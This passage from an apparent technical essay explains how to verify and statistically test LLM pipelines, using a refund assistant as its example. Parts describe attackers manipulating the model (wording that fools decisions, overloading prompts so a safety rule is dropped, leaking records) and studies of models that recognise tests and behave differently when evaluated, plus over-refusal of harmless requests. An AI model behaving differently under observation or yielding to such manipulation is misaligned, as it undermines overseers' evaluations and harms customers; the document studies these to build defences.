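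The bound falls because the explanation is incomplete. It accounts for most of the model's behaviour but leaves small numerical remainders that show no pattern. Since nobody knows how these remainders combine, the proof has to allow for the worst case. Suppose 100 remainders of size 0.01 affect the score of an answer. If their signs are unrelated, they will typically add up to about 0.1, but the worst case is 1. If the right answer leads by 0.5, the proof will fail even though the model will almost always choose that answer.

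Gross and colleagues identify these compounding errors as a key challenge. The way a proof handles them can greatly affect the accuracy it guarantees. Of two proofs that require about the same amount of computation, one guarantees 63% accuracy, while the other, which bounds part of the model more loosely, guarantees only 0.0003%. In a deep network, remainders from one layer would also pass through all the later ones.

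Later work has used the method on other explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites work by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues. It presents compact proofs mainly as a way to grade explanations, since a better explanation should give a tighter bound from a proof that takes less compute. Grading explanations seems a more realistic use for now than certifying a language model in a product.

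### A faster verifier would still need something to prove

Verification may well keep getting easier, so today's limits on network size may not be permanent. Two researchers built Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, in two months, with the coding agent Claude Code writing the program. The tool settled 3,108 problems in the main track without a penalty.

Faster verification doesn't help when nobody can state formally what the network should do. The competition's sentence classifiers are an example, because verifying them already takes little computation. The benchmark covers chatbots that must admit they aren't human and chatbots that answer medical questions. Its designers reworded each sentence in several ways, and a separate model turned each version into a point with 30 coordinates. They drew the smallest box around those points, and the verifier had to prove that every point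 inside the box received the same label.

The two leading tools settled all 1,080 boxes, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. But each box only approximates a set of sentences with the same meaning. It may include points that no sentence produces, so some counterexamples may be harmless. It may also leave out rewordings that the designers didn't think of, so a proof may not apply to the sentence a user types.

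The refund assistant has a worse version of the same problem. Even if verification took no effort, the shop would need a formal rule that defines the right decision for every email. There are only two possible decisions, so a program that could apply that rule could replace the model.

Some useful properties avoid this difficulty because they compare two runs. "The decision stays the same if only the customer's name changes" is precise, and it doesn't require anyone to define the right decision. Ordinary code could test this for a few names, but only a proof would cover all of them. A new version of the competition's specification language lets researchers state properties of this kind. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties in a benchmark of networks that help run databases and video streaming. Some of those properties required a larger input to give a larger output. Verification that takes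 less compute would be valuable for properties like these.

### Assuming nothing about the model

For most of what the shop cares about, its engineers can either prove something about the code around the model or test the model and accept a probabilistic result.

A typical compositional proof uses the network's specification in place of the network itself. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposed this for systems that combine a network with ordinary components. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) starts from the whole system's safety property and derives the specification that the network has to meet. A network verifier then proves that the network meets it, and a theorem prover handles the rest of the system.

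Nobody can do the network's half of that proof for the decision model. Engineers can still do the other half with the weakest possible specification, that the model outputs some text. They then treat that text as though an attacker had written every word. Anything they prove this way holds for every model, prompt and adapter.

The refund limit is a property of this kind. Let P be the price of the order and R the total that the payment tool has recorded as refunded, starting at 0. When the model requests a refund of amount a, the tool does the following:

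1. It rejects the request unless a is a whole number of pence greater than zero.
2. It rejects the request if R + a is greater than P.
3. Otherwise it changes R to R + a, saves the new value, and only then pays.

A rejected request leaves R unchanged, and an accepted one sets it to at most P. So R never exceeds P, and the tool never pays out more than R. This argument relies on the conditions already placed on the pipeline, such as order records that no other part can edit, but assumes nothing about the model.

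Allowing for every possible output also exposes mistakes that sensible test cases would miss. Suppose an order costs £80, the shop has already refunded £50, and the tool lacks step 1. The model requests a refund of −£100, which changes R to −£50. It then requests £130, which the tool allows because −50 + 130 is 80. If the bank ignored the negative payment, the customer has now received £180.

In step 3, the tool must save before it pays, because if it paid first and crashed before saving, it could pay the same refund again after restarting. A crash after saving but before paying may leave the customer waiting until someone notices, but the limit holds. The tool must also handle requests one at a time, because two simultaneous requests for £50 could both pass if each read R as 0.

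### Measuring what the code can't enforce

The payment tool can't check whether a customer deserves a refund, so the shop has to rely on testing to measure how accurate the decisions are. Staff could work out the right decisions for 1,000 past claims and find that the decision model got 30 wrong, which would give its 3% failure rate. The true rate on similar claims will differ somewhat, but statistics can bound the difference.

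The two kinds of evidence can support each other. Suppose the shop handles 10,000 claims a year, one for each order, and no order costs more than £100. At a failure rate of 3%, it should expect about 300 wrong decisions. Even if every wrong decision approved a refund that should have been denied, the limit in the code would keep the expected loss to £30,000 or less. Without that limit, the error rate would not bound the loss, because a single mistake could pay out any amount.

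If customers find wording that fools the model every time, the refund limit still holds, but the shop could lose up to £1 million over the year. Adding a limit of £1,000 a day to the same code would restrict the losses until staff noticed, but it would also delay some honest refunds on busy days. Neither limit prevents wrongful refusals, which the shop can reduce only by improving the decisions or having a person review the refusals.

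## Testing a part so that the result holds inside the pipeline

The decision model got 30 of 1,000 past claims wrong, but another thousand claims might have produced 24 errors or 37. The 95% Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the true failure rate is the rate at which 30 or fewer errors in 1,000 trials would happen only 5% of the time. That rate is just over 4%, so the shop can say with 95% confidence that the decision model fails on at most about 4% of claims like those tested.

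*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) applies this method to tools such as the shop's redactor. An engineer runs the tool on examples with known answers, counts the failures, and uses the resulting upper bound on the failure rate in later calculations about the whole agent.

If the true failure rate is q, then N independent trials all succeed with probability (1 − q)ᴺ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives an upper bound on q of 1 − 0.05^(1/N), which is roughly 3/N. Since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05, 299 trials without a failure support a claim of "at most 1%" with 95% confidence. One failure raises the number needed to 473. A claim of less than 0.1% takes 2,995 trials without a failure, as *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) calculates for false alarms from a detector of AI-written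 text.

The 95% describes the test method. If a part's true failure rate is above 1%, fewer than one in twenty such tests will show no failures. It doesn't follow that there is a 95% chance that this particular part's failure rate is below 1%.

*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) applies the bound to language models that translate plain English into a language for describing engineered systems. Only 309 of 604 first attempts passed the conformance check, but all 604 passed after a loop sent the errors back to the model for correction. This result supports a failure rate below about 0.5%, but only for that mixture of prompts and models.

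### What counts as a trial

Engineers used this kind of test on nuclear protection systems long before language models. *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) describes how the Sizewell B reactor's shutdown software was tested on 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a failure rate of at most 0.1% with 99% confidence. The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that the testers notice every failure, and that test inputs have the same distribution as inputs in operation. The first two assumptions are easy to meet in a reactor because the system resets after each shutdown and the right response to a simulated emergency is nearly always to shut down.

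Language models make both harder. Each step of an agent depends on the context before it, as Bensalem and colleagues point out, so a conversation of 299 consecutive steps counts as one trial, not 299 independent ones. Test emails that one model wrote from one prompt may also all omit the same kinds of cases. If reviewers notice only half of the redactor's leaks, 299 apparently clean drafts support a bound of 2% instead of 1%.

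Engineers can also invalidate the result by repeating the test until the part passes. A part that fails slightly more than 1% of the time passes a 299-trial test about 5% of the time, so it has a roughly even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. Engineers who want to look at results as they arrive need a sequential method, such as the one in Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj's *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), which remains valid whenever they stop.

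### Correcting for what the previous part sends

Suppose the shop tests a new redactor on drafts that its staff wrote, and the results support a failure rate of at most 1%. In the pipeline, the drafts come from the decision model, which quotes customers' emails much more often than staff do, so the same redactor gets more of the drafts that are hardest to redact.

Let f(x) be the probability that the part fails on input x, P(x) the probability of x in the test, and Q(x) the probability of x in live use. Summing P(x)f(x) over all inputs gives the failure rate in the test, and summing Q(x)f(x) gives the failure rate in live use. Two rules limit the difference between these two rates.

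Two bounds limit how much a part's failure rate can rise when its inputs change from the test distribution P to the live distribution Q. The first uses the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of inputs. The failure rate can rise by at most this distance. The second uses w, the largest ratio of Q(x) to P(x) for any input x. No input is more than w times as common in live use as in the test, so the live failure rate is at most w times the test failure rate.

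Suppose 4% of the test drafts quote the customer's email but 20% of live drafts do, and the drafts within each group are otherwise alike. The distance is 16 percentage points and w is 5. If the redactor fails on 1% of test drafts, the distance rule allows a live failure rate of up to 17%, while the ratio rule allows up to 5%. The live rate reaches 5% if the redactor fails on a quarter of the drafts that quote an email and on no others.

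The distance rule works better when a small share of live inputs is of a kind the test didn't include. If 0.5% of live drafts are in Welsh, the test had none, and the rest are distributed as before, no finite w exists. But the distance is 0.5 points, so the live failure rate is at most 1.5%.

Engineers can allow for the shift in advance. If they expect w to be 5 and want a failure rate of at most 1% in live use, they need to show a rate of at most 0.2% in the test, which takes 1,497 clean trials. Adding tests of rare inputs is often a better use of effort. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) gives an example in which 3,000 clean tests support a bound of about 0.1%, but only six of them cover the rarest class of input. If that class grows from 0.2% to 10.2% of live inputs, w is 51 and the bound rises to about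 5%. With 300 extra tests of that class, the bound would rise only to about 0.22%.

Engineers can't calculate w directly for text because almost every email is unique, so they have to group the inputs and may overlook a difference within the groups. For example, if they grouped claim records by product, the test and live records could have the same mix of products even if every live date was in the wrong format. A more reliable approach is to run the earlier parts on real emails, save their outputs, and test the next part on those. The test inputs then come from the same source as the live ones until someone changes an earlier part or the customers' emails change.

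Both rules also assume that f(x) stays the same. If the shop shortens its refund period, the correct decision on an identical claim may change, and comparing the inputs will not reveal this. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tests both kinds of change on a classifier that can decline to answer. When the share of out-of-scope requests rose to 30%, the classifier's accuracy on the requests it answered fell to 75.3%. Correcting for the new mix restored accuracy to 93.5%, but the classifier then answered only 45.5% of requests. When the correct answers changed instead, the researchers needed newly labelled examples, and after a large enough change the recalibrated classifier declined every request.

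Inputs unlike any in the test are an even worse problem, because the test results can't establish whether the part works on them. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) proves this by comparing two possible worlds, one in which the part always works on the untested inputs and one in which it always fails on them. Every test result is the same in both worlds, so no analysis of the results can determine which world is the real one.

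The damage in practice varies a lot. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) calibrated network-traffic classifiers to output sets of labels that include the right one at least 90% of the time. On traffic from another dataset, the sets never included the right label in any of the 12 combinations tested, even where the model's top guess was right 78% of the time. Nearly all the sets were empty, so an operator would at least have noticed the failure. *CARE* (2026), a safety check for omissions in medical summaries, did much better. Thresholds set on one dataset kept violations within the 15% limit in 19 of 20 transfers to another, and the exception reached 15.5%. The thresholds had left a wide margin, which absorbed much of the shift between datasets.

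### The price of testing part by part

Suppose a chain has ten parts and fails if any part fails. To show with 95% confidence that the chain fails at most 1% of the time, testers need to run the assembled chain 299 times without a failure.

If the engineers certify each part separately and add up the failure rates, each part can fail at most 0.1% of the time. Each certificate also needs higher confidence, because any of the ten could be wrong. Allowing each a 0.5% chance of error keeps the total at 5%. Solving 0.999ᴺ = 0.005 gives about 5,300 trials without a failure per part, or 53,000 in all.

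Most of that testing comes from giving every part its own certificate. Bishop and Povyakalo's 2020 paper shows that engineers who only need a claim about the chain can pool the results of 300 clean trials of each part. Suppose the parts' failure rates add up to 1%. If one part causes every failure, its 300 trials have slightly less than a 5% chance of all being clean. If the failures are spread evenly over ten parts, each part fails only 0.1% of the time, but there are 3,000 trials, and the chance that all are clean is again slightly less than 5%. The argument doesn't require the parts to fail independently in use.

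| Test | Clean trials | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Assembled chain | 299 | The chain fails at most 1% of the time |
| Ten parts, pooled | 3,000 | The chain fails at most 1% of the time |
| Ten parts, certified separately | About 53,000 | Each part fails at most 0.1% of the time, so the chain fails at most 1% |

Pooling takes about as much computing as testing the chain, because running a ten-part chain 299 times means 2,990 part runs. But engineers have to check ten times as many results and give each part the inputs it would get in the chain. Separate certificates are still useful when each supplier has to vouch for its own part, or when some trials fail, since the pooled calculation assumes none do.

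Reusing parts can make it worthwhile to certify each one, even though this takes the most trials for a single chain. With two options for each of the ten parts, the shop has 20 parts and 1,024 possible chains. Testing every chain takes about 306,000 runs. Certifying every part takes about 106,000 trials and pooling takes 6,000, assuming that swapping one part doesn't change what the later ones receive.

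Testing a component can also be much faster than testing the whole pipeline. A single end-to-end task can take an AI agent hours, according to *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (2026). To test the redactor, an engineer can insert made-up phone numbers into thousands of drafts and have code check whether any remain. Component tests can also cover rare cases. If one email in 1,000 leads to a draft containing bank details, 299 end-to-end runs have a 74% chance of including none, but an engineer can give the redactor 300 such drafts directly.

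The assembled pipeline still has to be tested. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) found that agents often failed in the full pipeline at stages they could do reliably alone. Agents using Claude Opus 4.6 could do the final statistical comparison on its own, but no agent passed that stage when running the whole pipeline. The researchers then inserted correct data at two points in the pipeline to find where the failures began. This can distinguish a stage that fails on correct inputs from one that fails only because an earlier stage gave it bad data.

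A component can also score well on safety while causing problems for the rest of the pipeline. Of the 44 models in *False Floors* (2026), the one with the lowest rate of harmful answers refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate. A shop that chose its decision model only by its rate of harmful answers might end up with one that turns away honest customers.

### When someone chooses the inputs

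A failure rate measures how often a part fails in ordinary use, so a low rate doesn't protect the shop from a customer who keeps repeating wording that fools the decision model. The ratio rule doesn't help either, because an attacker can make a rare input as common as they like.

An attacker may not need to know of a weakness. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 299 attempts will succeed.

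Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore state that their calculation assumes tool failures don't depend on the attacker's actions. They suggest justifying this assumption by showing either that the tool receives only inputs an attacker can't influence, or that its training makes it robust to the changes an attacker could make. They don't test whether either condition holds. The shop's redactor fails the first, because the drafts quote customers' emails.

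If an attacker can choose the kind of input but not its details, about 300 trials of each kind without a failure support a 1% upper bound on the failure rate for any mixture of those kinds, by a formula in Bishop and Povyakalo's 2016 paper. Twenty kinds of email would need about 6,000 trials. The bound no longer holds if the attacker can also choose the wording.

The shop can also test against a specific attacker. Suppose an attacking program gets 100 attempts to make the assistant leak each of 299 randomly chosen customer records, and never succeeds. The shop can then claim with 95% confidence that this program, with 100 attempts, would succeed on at most 1% of similar records. A more capable attacker might succeed on all of them. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* reports the same limitation in OpenAI's audits, in which AI agents search for misbehaviour: the results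 depend on the auditors' access and resources, and don't show how often a problem occurs in real use. The shop needs a restriction in code, such as the refund limit, to make a claim that covers every attacker.

### Prompt wording and models that recognise tests

A test of a prompt stage covers only the template it used, and another team may install the stage with a different one. Some older models were very sensitive to such changes. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45.48 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, a Meta model from 2023. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites differences of up to 76 points from formatting alone in a smaller model of the same family, but cautions that these tests measured ability. Whether safety scores are as sensitive has not yet been tested.

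Other results suggest that the problem depends on the model and task. *FIN-bench-v2* (2025), a set of Finnish-language tests, found that scores for different wordings were often close. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) compared four models on seven tasks, using 140,000 outputs, and found sharp differences between models. Much of the effect came from answers that code couldn't parse. Such answers are real failures in a pipeline, though requiring an output format can prevent some of them. Engineers should test with the template they intend to use in the pipeline, or with several templates if it may vary.

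A harder problem is that models can often recognise a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or real use. Given a random transcript of each kind, the models would rank the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This measures whether models can recognise a test when asked, but not whether they behave differently as a result.

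Some models behave differently when tested, but the direction varies. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* quotes Anthropic's finding that this 2025 model generally behaved "unusually well" after recognising a test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports the opposite result from a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, which compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations during real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

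The models' interpretation of the test seems to have affected their success. Those that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for those that took it as a test of resisting malicious instructions. The test cases matched the real cases only approximately, so some of the gap may have other causes.

The effect may also be small for many models. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites an earlier study that found a compliance gap of more than 1% in only 5 of 25 models. But engineers can't correct a test score by a fixed amount, because the effect can raise or lower it. The input-shift rules don't help either if every test contains some clue that never appears in real use, because the test and live inputs then don't overlap.

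More realistic tests should reduce the problem. Replaying real conversations isn't always enough, because OpenAI found that models can notice inconsistencies in simulated tool replies. The shop can avoid simulation by checking a random sample of the replies its assistant produces in live use. If 299 replies sampled from last month contain no personal data, the 1% bound applies to that month's mail with no correction for input shift. But any leak in the sample has already reached a customer, unless staff read the sampled replies before they go out.

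## Joining prompts into stages

The simplest way to combine prompts is to paste their instructions into one prompt. Suppose the shop's lawyers write a rule about what the assistant may promise, the brand team writes one about tone, and the accounts team requires the order number in every reply. Each team tests its own rule, and an engineer then adds them all to the decision model's instruction. The model reads them as a single text, so any rule can affect how well it follows the others.

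### Compliance falls as the prompt fills up

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) introduced the IFScale benchmark in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* They asked 20 models to write a business report containing between 10 and 500 required words, and used code to count how many appeared. At 500 words, the best model included 68%. The two strongest models stayed almost perfect up to 150 words or more before declining, while the weakest fell quickly and levelled off at 7% to 15%. When many words were required, most models left words out much more often than they used a near miss, such as "accountable" for "accountability".

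Those limits are already out of date. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports that 2026 models included all 500 words when the benchmark was rerun. The limit varied by model but was closer to 2,000, and GPT-5.5 stayed at 99% up to 5,000 apart from one dip. Arize sells software for monitoring AI agents and hasn't yet published a formal paper. Before testing the new models, it reran three of the original ones and got results within about ten points of those published.

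However, including a word is an unusually easy instruction. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on prompts with 1 to 12 instructions, drawn from 36 kinds that code can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs or avoiding a certain letter. On average, models followed a single instruction 72% of the time, and each added instruction multiplied the rate for every instruction by about 0.92. With eight instructions, models followed each one about 41% of the time and all eight only 5.7% of the time. GPT-5.5 was again the best model, but with seven instructions it followed all of them less than half the time. Across all the prompts, models included required words 80% of the time but wrote the required number of sentences only 54% of the time.

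These tests leave out rules about tone or truth, which code can't check, and many of their instructions are more like puzzles than anything a shop would write. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) tests the kind of prompt companies use, with requirements for format, length, citations and tone. As the number of instructions rose from one to twenty, the share followed fell from about 96% to 60% for a Claude Sonnet model, 43% for a Gemini model and 20% for GPT-5-mini. A model can drop an instruction without causing an error, so the shop would have to check for it.

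Some of the decline comes from conflicts between instructions. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) presents a tool that scores these conflicts, and finds that they help explain why performance falls as developers add instructions. An instruction can also make a model worse at the task itself. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) cites a case in which a requirement about the form of the answer cut a model's accuracy on arithmetic problems from 93% to 27%. It also notes that repeating an instruction at the end of the prompt often restores compliance to 90–100%.

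The dropped instruction could be a safety rule. Vasileva suggests that an attacker could cause this deliberately by filling a prompt with demands. She didn't test such an attack, but a customer could easily attempt one by asking for a reply in four short paragraphs, in rhyme, with no word repeated.

### Multiplying the rates for single instructions

Multiplying the rates at which a model follows each team's rule when tested separately can give a poor prediction of how often it will follow all the rules together. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Instructions Multiply*, using six models, most of them from 2024, and up to ten instructions that didn't conflict. For ten instructions, the predictions were off by 34 percentage points on average. Using each instruction's rate in the presence of the other nine cut the average error to 2 points.

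You can multiply the rates at which a model follows each rule to get the rate at which it follows all of them, but only if you measured each rate with the full prompt. Suppose the model follows each of ten rules 97% of the time when the rule is alone. The product is 0.97¹⁰, or 74%. If each rate falls to 90% when all ten rules are in the prompt, the true figure is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Some rates fall much further. In a programming test, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a line-length limit 99% of the time when that was the only style rule and 20% of the time when there were five others. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate fell from 97% to 2%.

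Vasileva's results are consistent with this. Within one response, failures on different instructions were nearly independent, with an average correlation of 0.067. The main exceptions were instructions that depend on the same feature of the output. For example, a model that writes the wrong number of sentences will fail every rule that counts sentences. However, raising her overall average of 41% to the eighth power gives less than 0.1%, far below the actual 5.7% for eight instructions. This is probably because the average mixes strong models with weak ones, and the strong ones account for most of the successes.

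This makes it hard to predict the whole from its parts, because the rate that predicts the result depends on the rest of the prompt as well as the instruction. An engineer can measure that rate only by running the full prompt, and the same runs would show how often the model follows every instruction, with no need to multiply. A formula can reduce this testing. Harada and colleagues fitted one that uses only the number of instructions. When they fitted it to prompts with up to nine instructions, it predicted the result for ten with an average error of 3 points. When they used prompts with only up to five, the error was 15 points.

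Choosing a model by its performance on single instructions is also risky. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked second of Vasileva's 15 models with one instruction but eleventh by its average rate over all the prompts. The settings can matter as much as the model. Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth to second when Vasileva allowed it four times as much output.

### Separate calls with typed messages

Splitting the work into separate calls leaves each call with fewer instructions to follow. *AGENTIF* (2025) suggests this for long agent instructions, after finding that every model it tested had a success rate close to zero on instructions longer than 6,000 words. In the refund assistant, one call could decide the claim and another could write the reply, which would put the refund policy and the rule about tone in separate contexts. But each call would then have access only to the information that the code passes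 to it.

Engineers usually make the connection between calls a typed interface, which lists the fields a message must have and the values each field may take. Constrained decoding can enforce such a type while the model writes:

1. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token.
2. Code sets the probability to zero for any token that could not lead to a permitted message.
3. Code rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and picks the next token from them.

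If the code is correct, every finished message has the right form, regardless of the model's weights or what the customer's email contains. The next stage can rely on this without testing the model. The guarantee doesn't cover messages cut off at the output limit, so code must still reject those.

A message can match its required format and still be false. Suppose the reason field allows only "damaged" and "late", but a customer received the wrong item. Without constrained decoding, the model would write "wrong item" with probability 80%, "damaged" with 15% and "late" with 5%. Constrained decoding removes the true answer and rescales the others to 75% and 25%, so the next stage receives a valid record with a false reason. The next stage would probably have rejected "wrong item", and someone would have noticed. Allowing "other", and having code send those claims to a person, fixes this case.

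A type also doesn't guarantee that a message is complete. Even if the claim record had a required field for conditions like the lamp customer's, the model could fill it with "none".

Types can also replace some of the prompt's instructions. If the decision must be "approve", "refuse" or "ask a person", code can enforce the list and the engineer can delete the instruction to choose from it. Vasileva leaves open whether enforcing some constraints this way would help a model follow the rest.

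*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) compared simple pipelines of a planner, an executor and a critic with versions that checked each stage's output and passed it on in a consistent format. When all three stages used a Claude Sonnet model, accuracy on programming problems was 61% in the simple pipeline and 98% in the checked one. On logic problems, the change across eight combinations of models ranged from a loss of 0.1 points to a gain of 3.8. Every stage in both designs received the original question, so the experiment doesn't measure what happens when a stage has only the previous stage's message.

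### The Decomposition Tax study

In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) built pipelines that solve mathematics problems in stages and ran each one in two ways. In the strict version, every stage after the first receives only the previous stage's output. In the full version, those stages also receive the original problem, a step the researchers call re-grounding. The model, stages, instructions and output limit are the same in both. The decomposition tax is the accuracy of the full version minus the accuracy of the strict one.

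The tests covered 21 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) with 1 to 24 billion parameters. The problems came from the GSM-Hard and MATH-500 benchmarks, and each comparison used the same 200 problems for both versions. The main pipeline has four stages. The first lists the numbers in the problem and what must be found, and later stages write the arithmetic and give the answer.

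The largest tax was 40.5 points, for Google's gemma-3-12B. These are its results on MATH-500, with those of the three newest models in the study:

| Model | Strict pipeline | Full pipeline | Single call |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-12B | 15.0% | 55.5% | 79.5% |
| gemma-4-12B | 45.0% | 82.0% | 86.5% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 55.5% | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 55.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |

Of the 20 models that ran this pipeline, 17 scored clearly lower with it than with a single call on MATH-500, and 16 did so on GSM-Hard. Where a single call beat the strict pipeline by more than five points, showing the problem to every stage recovered a median of 63% of the difference.

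The full version might help only because it gives the model more text to read. To check this, the researchers ran a placebo on GSM-Hard that kept the problem's layout and replaced all but at most one of its words with blanks. The placebo supplied at least 60% of the extra tokens, yet accuracy fell by half a point to one point on the three models they tried. They didn't run it on MATH-500, where the tax was largest. Showing half of the problem also recovered almost nothing.

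### What the first stage leaves out

A list of the numbers is damaging because it can omit the relationship between them. Suppose Tom has three times as many marbles as Ann, they have 24 together, and the question is how many Ann has. A list might contain 3, 24 and "Ann's marbles". A later stage could reasonably divide 24 by 3 and answer 8. The right answer is 6, because Tom has three of the four equal shares and Ann has one.

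Bu and colleagues tested this by changing a few words in one stage's instruction. In a three-stage pipeline, asking gemma-3-12B for a list of the numerical quantities led to a tax of 36.5 points. When they also asked for "every relationship stated between them", the tax fell to 7.0 points. Adding this clause reduced the tax on all nine models tested on MATH-500 and on three of the four tested on GSM-Hard. Writing the message as prose also reduced the tax for gemma-3-12B, to 11.5 points without the clause and 4.5 with it.

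Another experiment tested which stage should see the problem again if only one can, using a pipeline whose only lossy interface was between the second and third stages. On all seven models and both benchmarks, showing the problem to the third stage worked better than showing it to the second. With gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, showing it to the third stage recovered 23.5 of the 25 points recovered by showing it to every stage. Showing it to the second stage instead gave a result 2.5 points worse than no repair, and all seven models did somewhat worse than no repair with that choice on MATH-500. This makes sense because the second stage can read the whole problem, but its output is still condensed by the instruction that caused the loss.

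### A prediction from the parts that failed

The most important result for compositional reasoning is that a rule for predicting which stages would incur the tax failed. The rule was based on the type of interface and the type of stage receiving the message. Under the rule, a stage that received a condensed message would incur the tax if it had to output only an arithmetic expression, but not if it could reason step by step, since it could then work out what was missing. This was plausible because, in another experiment, forbidding a stage to reason had increased the tax on 10 of 11 models.

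Before running two new pipelines, the researchers recorded their predictions and the criteria for judging them. They compared their main rule with a rival that used only the interface type. Four predictions would decide between the two rules, and the main rule would be refuted if it lost on two of them. It lost on three, and the fourth produced no valid result.

One of the new pipelines contained two identical condensing interfaces. The first led to a stage that could only write an expression, and the second led to a stage that could reason. The table gives the accuracy, in percentage points, recovered by showing the problem to each stage alone.

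| Model | Expression only (rule predicts a tax) | Free to reason (rule predicts none) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.0 | 27.0 |
| gemma-3-12B | 9.0 | 46.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 24.5 |
| phi-4 | 3.0 | 3.5 |

The order was the reverse of the prediction on all four models. In the other new pipeline, every interface was supposed to pass on enough information, so the rule predicted no tax at any of them. The measured taxes were −8.5, 6.0, 9.5 and 10.5 points. On two models, showing the problem to a stage that only formatted the answer gained 14 points, although under the rule this couldn't help.

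Perhaps the performance loss occurs mainly in whichever stage does most of the reasoning. Results from the new pipelines can't confirm this, because the stage that solved the problem was also the one allowed to reason. Bu and colleagues now locate the loss by showing the problem to one stage at a time and measuring the change.

The failure refutes one simple rule, tested on a few small models, and a better rule may exist. But a builder would need a rule of this kind to predict a pipeline's behaviour from a description of its parts. The researchers had full control of the prompts, a precise description of each interface and earlier experiments to learn from, and they still got the order backwards. Replacing the model can also change the pattern. On the older models, the content and form of the message usually mattered more than whether the next stage could reason, but on gemma-4-12B the reverse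 was true.

### How far the result reaches

Bu and colleagues measured accuracy in mathematics, not safety, on models of at most 24 billion parameters, so their results can't show how large the tax would be for today's strongest models. They also tried one non-mathematical task, and the tax was smaller in all four comparisons, which covered only two models. They cite a 2023 study of question answering in which moving subquestions into separate contexts lowered a Claude-family model's score by 3.8 points, though that change also altered the number of calls.

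Many real pipelines pass on more than the strict version does, and some give each stage all the earlier answers. The study doesn't separate the effect of losing those answers from the effect of losing the original problem. It also didn't test whether the strict pipeline could catch up if it spent the same number of extra tokens on reasoning. Even with the problem restored at every stage, the main pipeline scored 12 points below a single call on average. Splitting up a job may be a mistake if one call can do it and the engineers have no other reason for separate stages, such as keeping hostile text away from a sensitive decision.

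A similar loss could cause a safety failure in the refund assistant. Suppose case files become long, so the shop adds a stage that summarises them for the decision model. A staff member has written, "Refund £60 for the coat, only if the item was returned." The new stage shortens this to "Staff agreed to refund £60 for the coat." The decision model then approves the refund even though the customer has not returned the coat.

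None of the guarantees so far would stop this. The record has the right form, £60 is within the refund limit, and the reply contains no personal data. As in the marbles problem, the number was passed on without the condition attached to it. Nobody has yet shown that safety conditions are lost as often as mathematical relationships, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the subject.

### A procedure for the builder

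The builder should start by listing the information that each stage must pass to the next. For a stage that summarizes a case file, the list might include amounts, deadlines, conditions, refusals and who said what. The last item matters because "the customer says staff agreed" is very different from "staff agreed". The builder then adds the list to the stage's instruction and its contract. "Copy every condition word for word" is a better instruction than "include the important details", partly because code can check whether the summary follows it.

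Next, the builder tests whether the summaries keep those items. One way is to insert known conditions into 299 case files from the live pipeline and use code to search the summaries for them. If every condition appears, the builder can be 95% confident that the summaries lose conditions like these less than 1% of the time.

A second test shows whether the loss affects decisions. The shop runs 200 claims through the pipeline with and without the original notes. Suppose including the notes corrects 24 decisions and spoils 4, a net gain of 10 percentage points. If the notes made no difference, each of the 28 changed decisions would be equally likely to improve or get worse, and a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 5,500 tests. Bu and colleagues used the same kind of test, and with 200 problems they could typically detect a difference of about 5.5 points. The shop would therefore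 need many more claims to find a rare but expensive loss.

If the summary leaves out something a later stage needs, the builder gives that stage the original source and runs the test again. This creates a problem that the mathematics study didn't have, because the full case file includes the customer's emails, which may be hostile. Ordinary code can instead pass only the staff notes directly to the later stage, provided that customers can't write in the notes field. The payment tool could also reject the refund until the warehouse record shows that the coat has arrived, which would protect the shop even if the summary omitted that condition.

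## Calculating the failure rate of a chain

Each stage of the refund assistant will sometimes make a mistake, even when it receives all the information it needs. The extraction stage fails on 2% of emails, the decision model on 3% and the redactor on 1%. The chain succeeds only if all three succeed, so the shop wants to know how often at least one fails.

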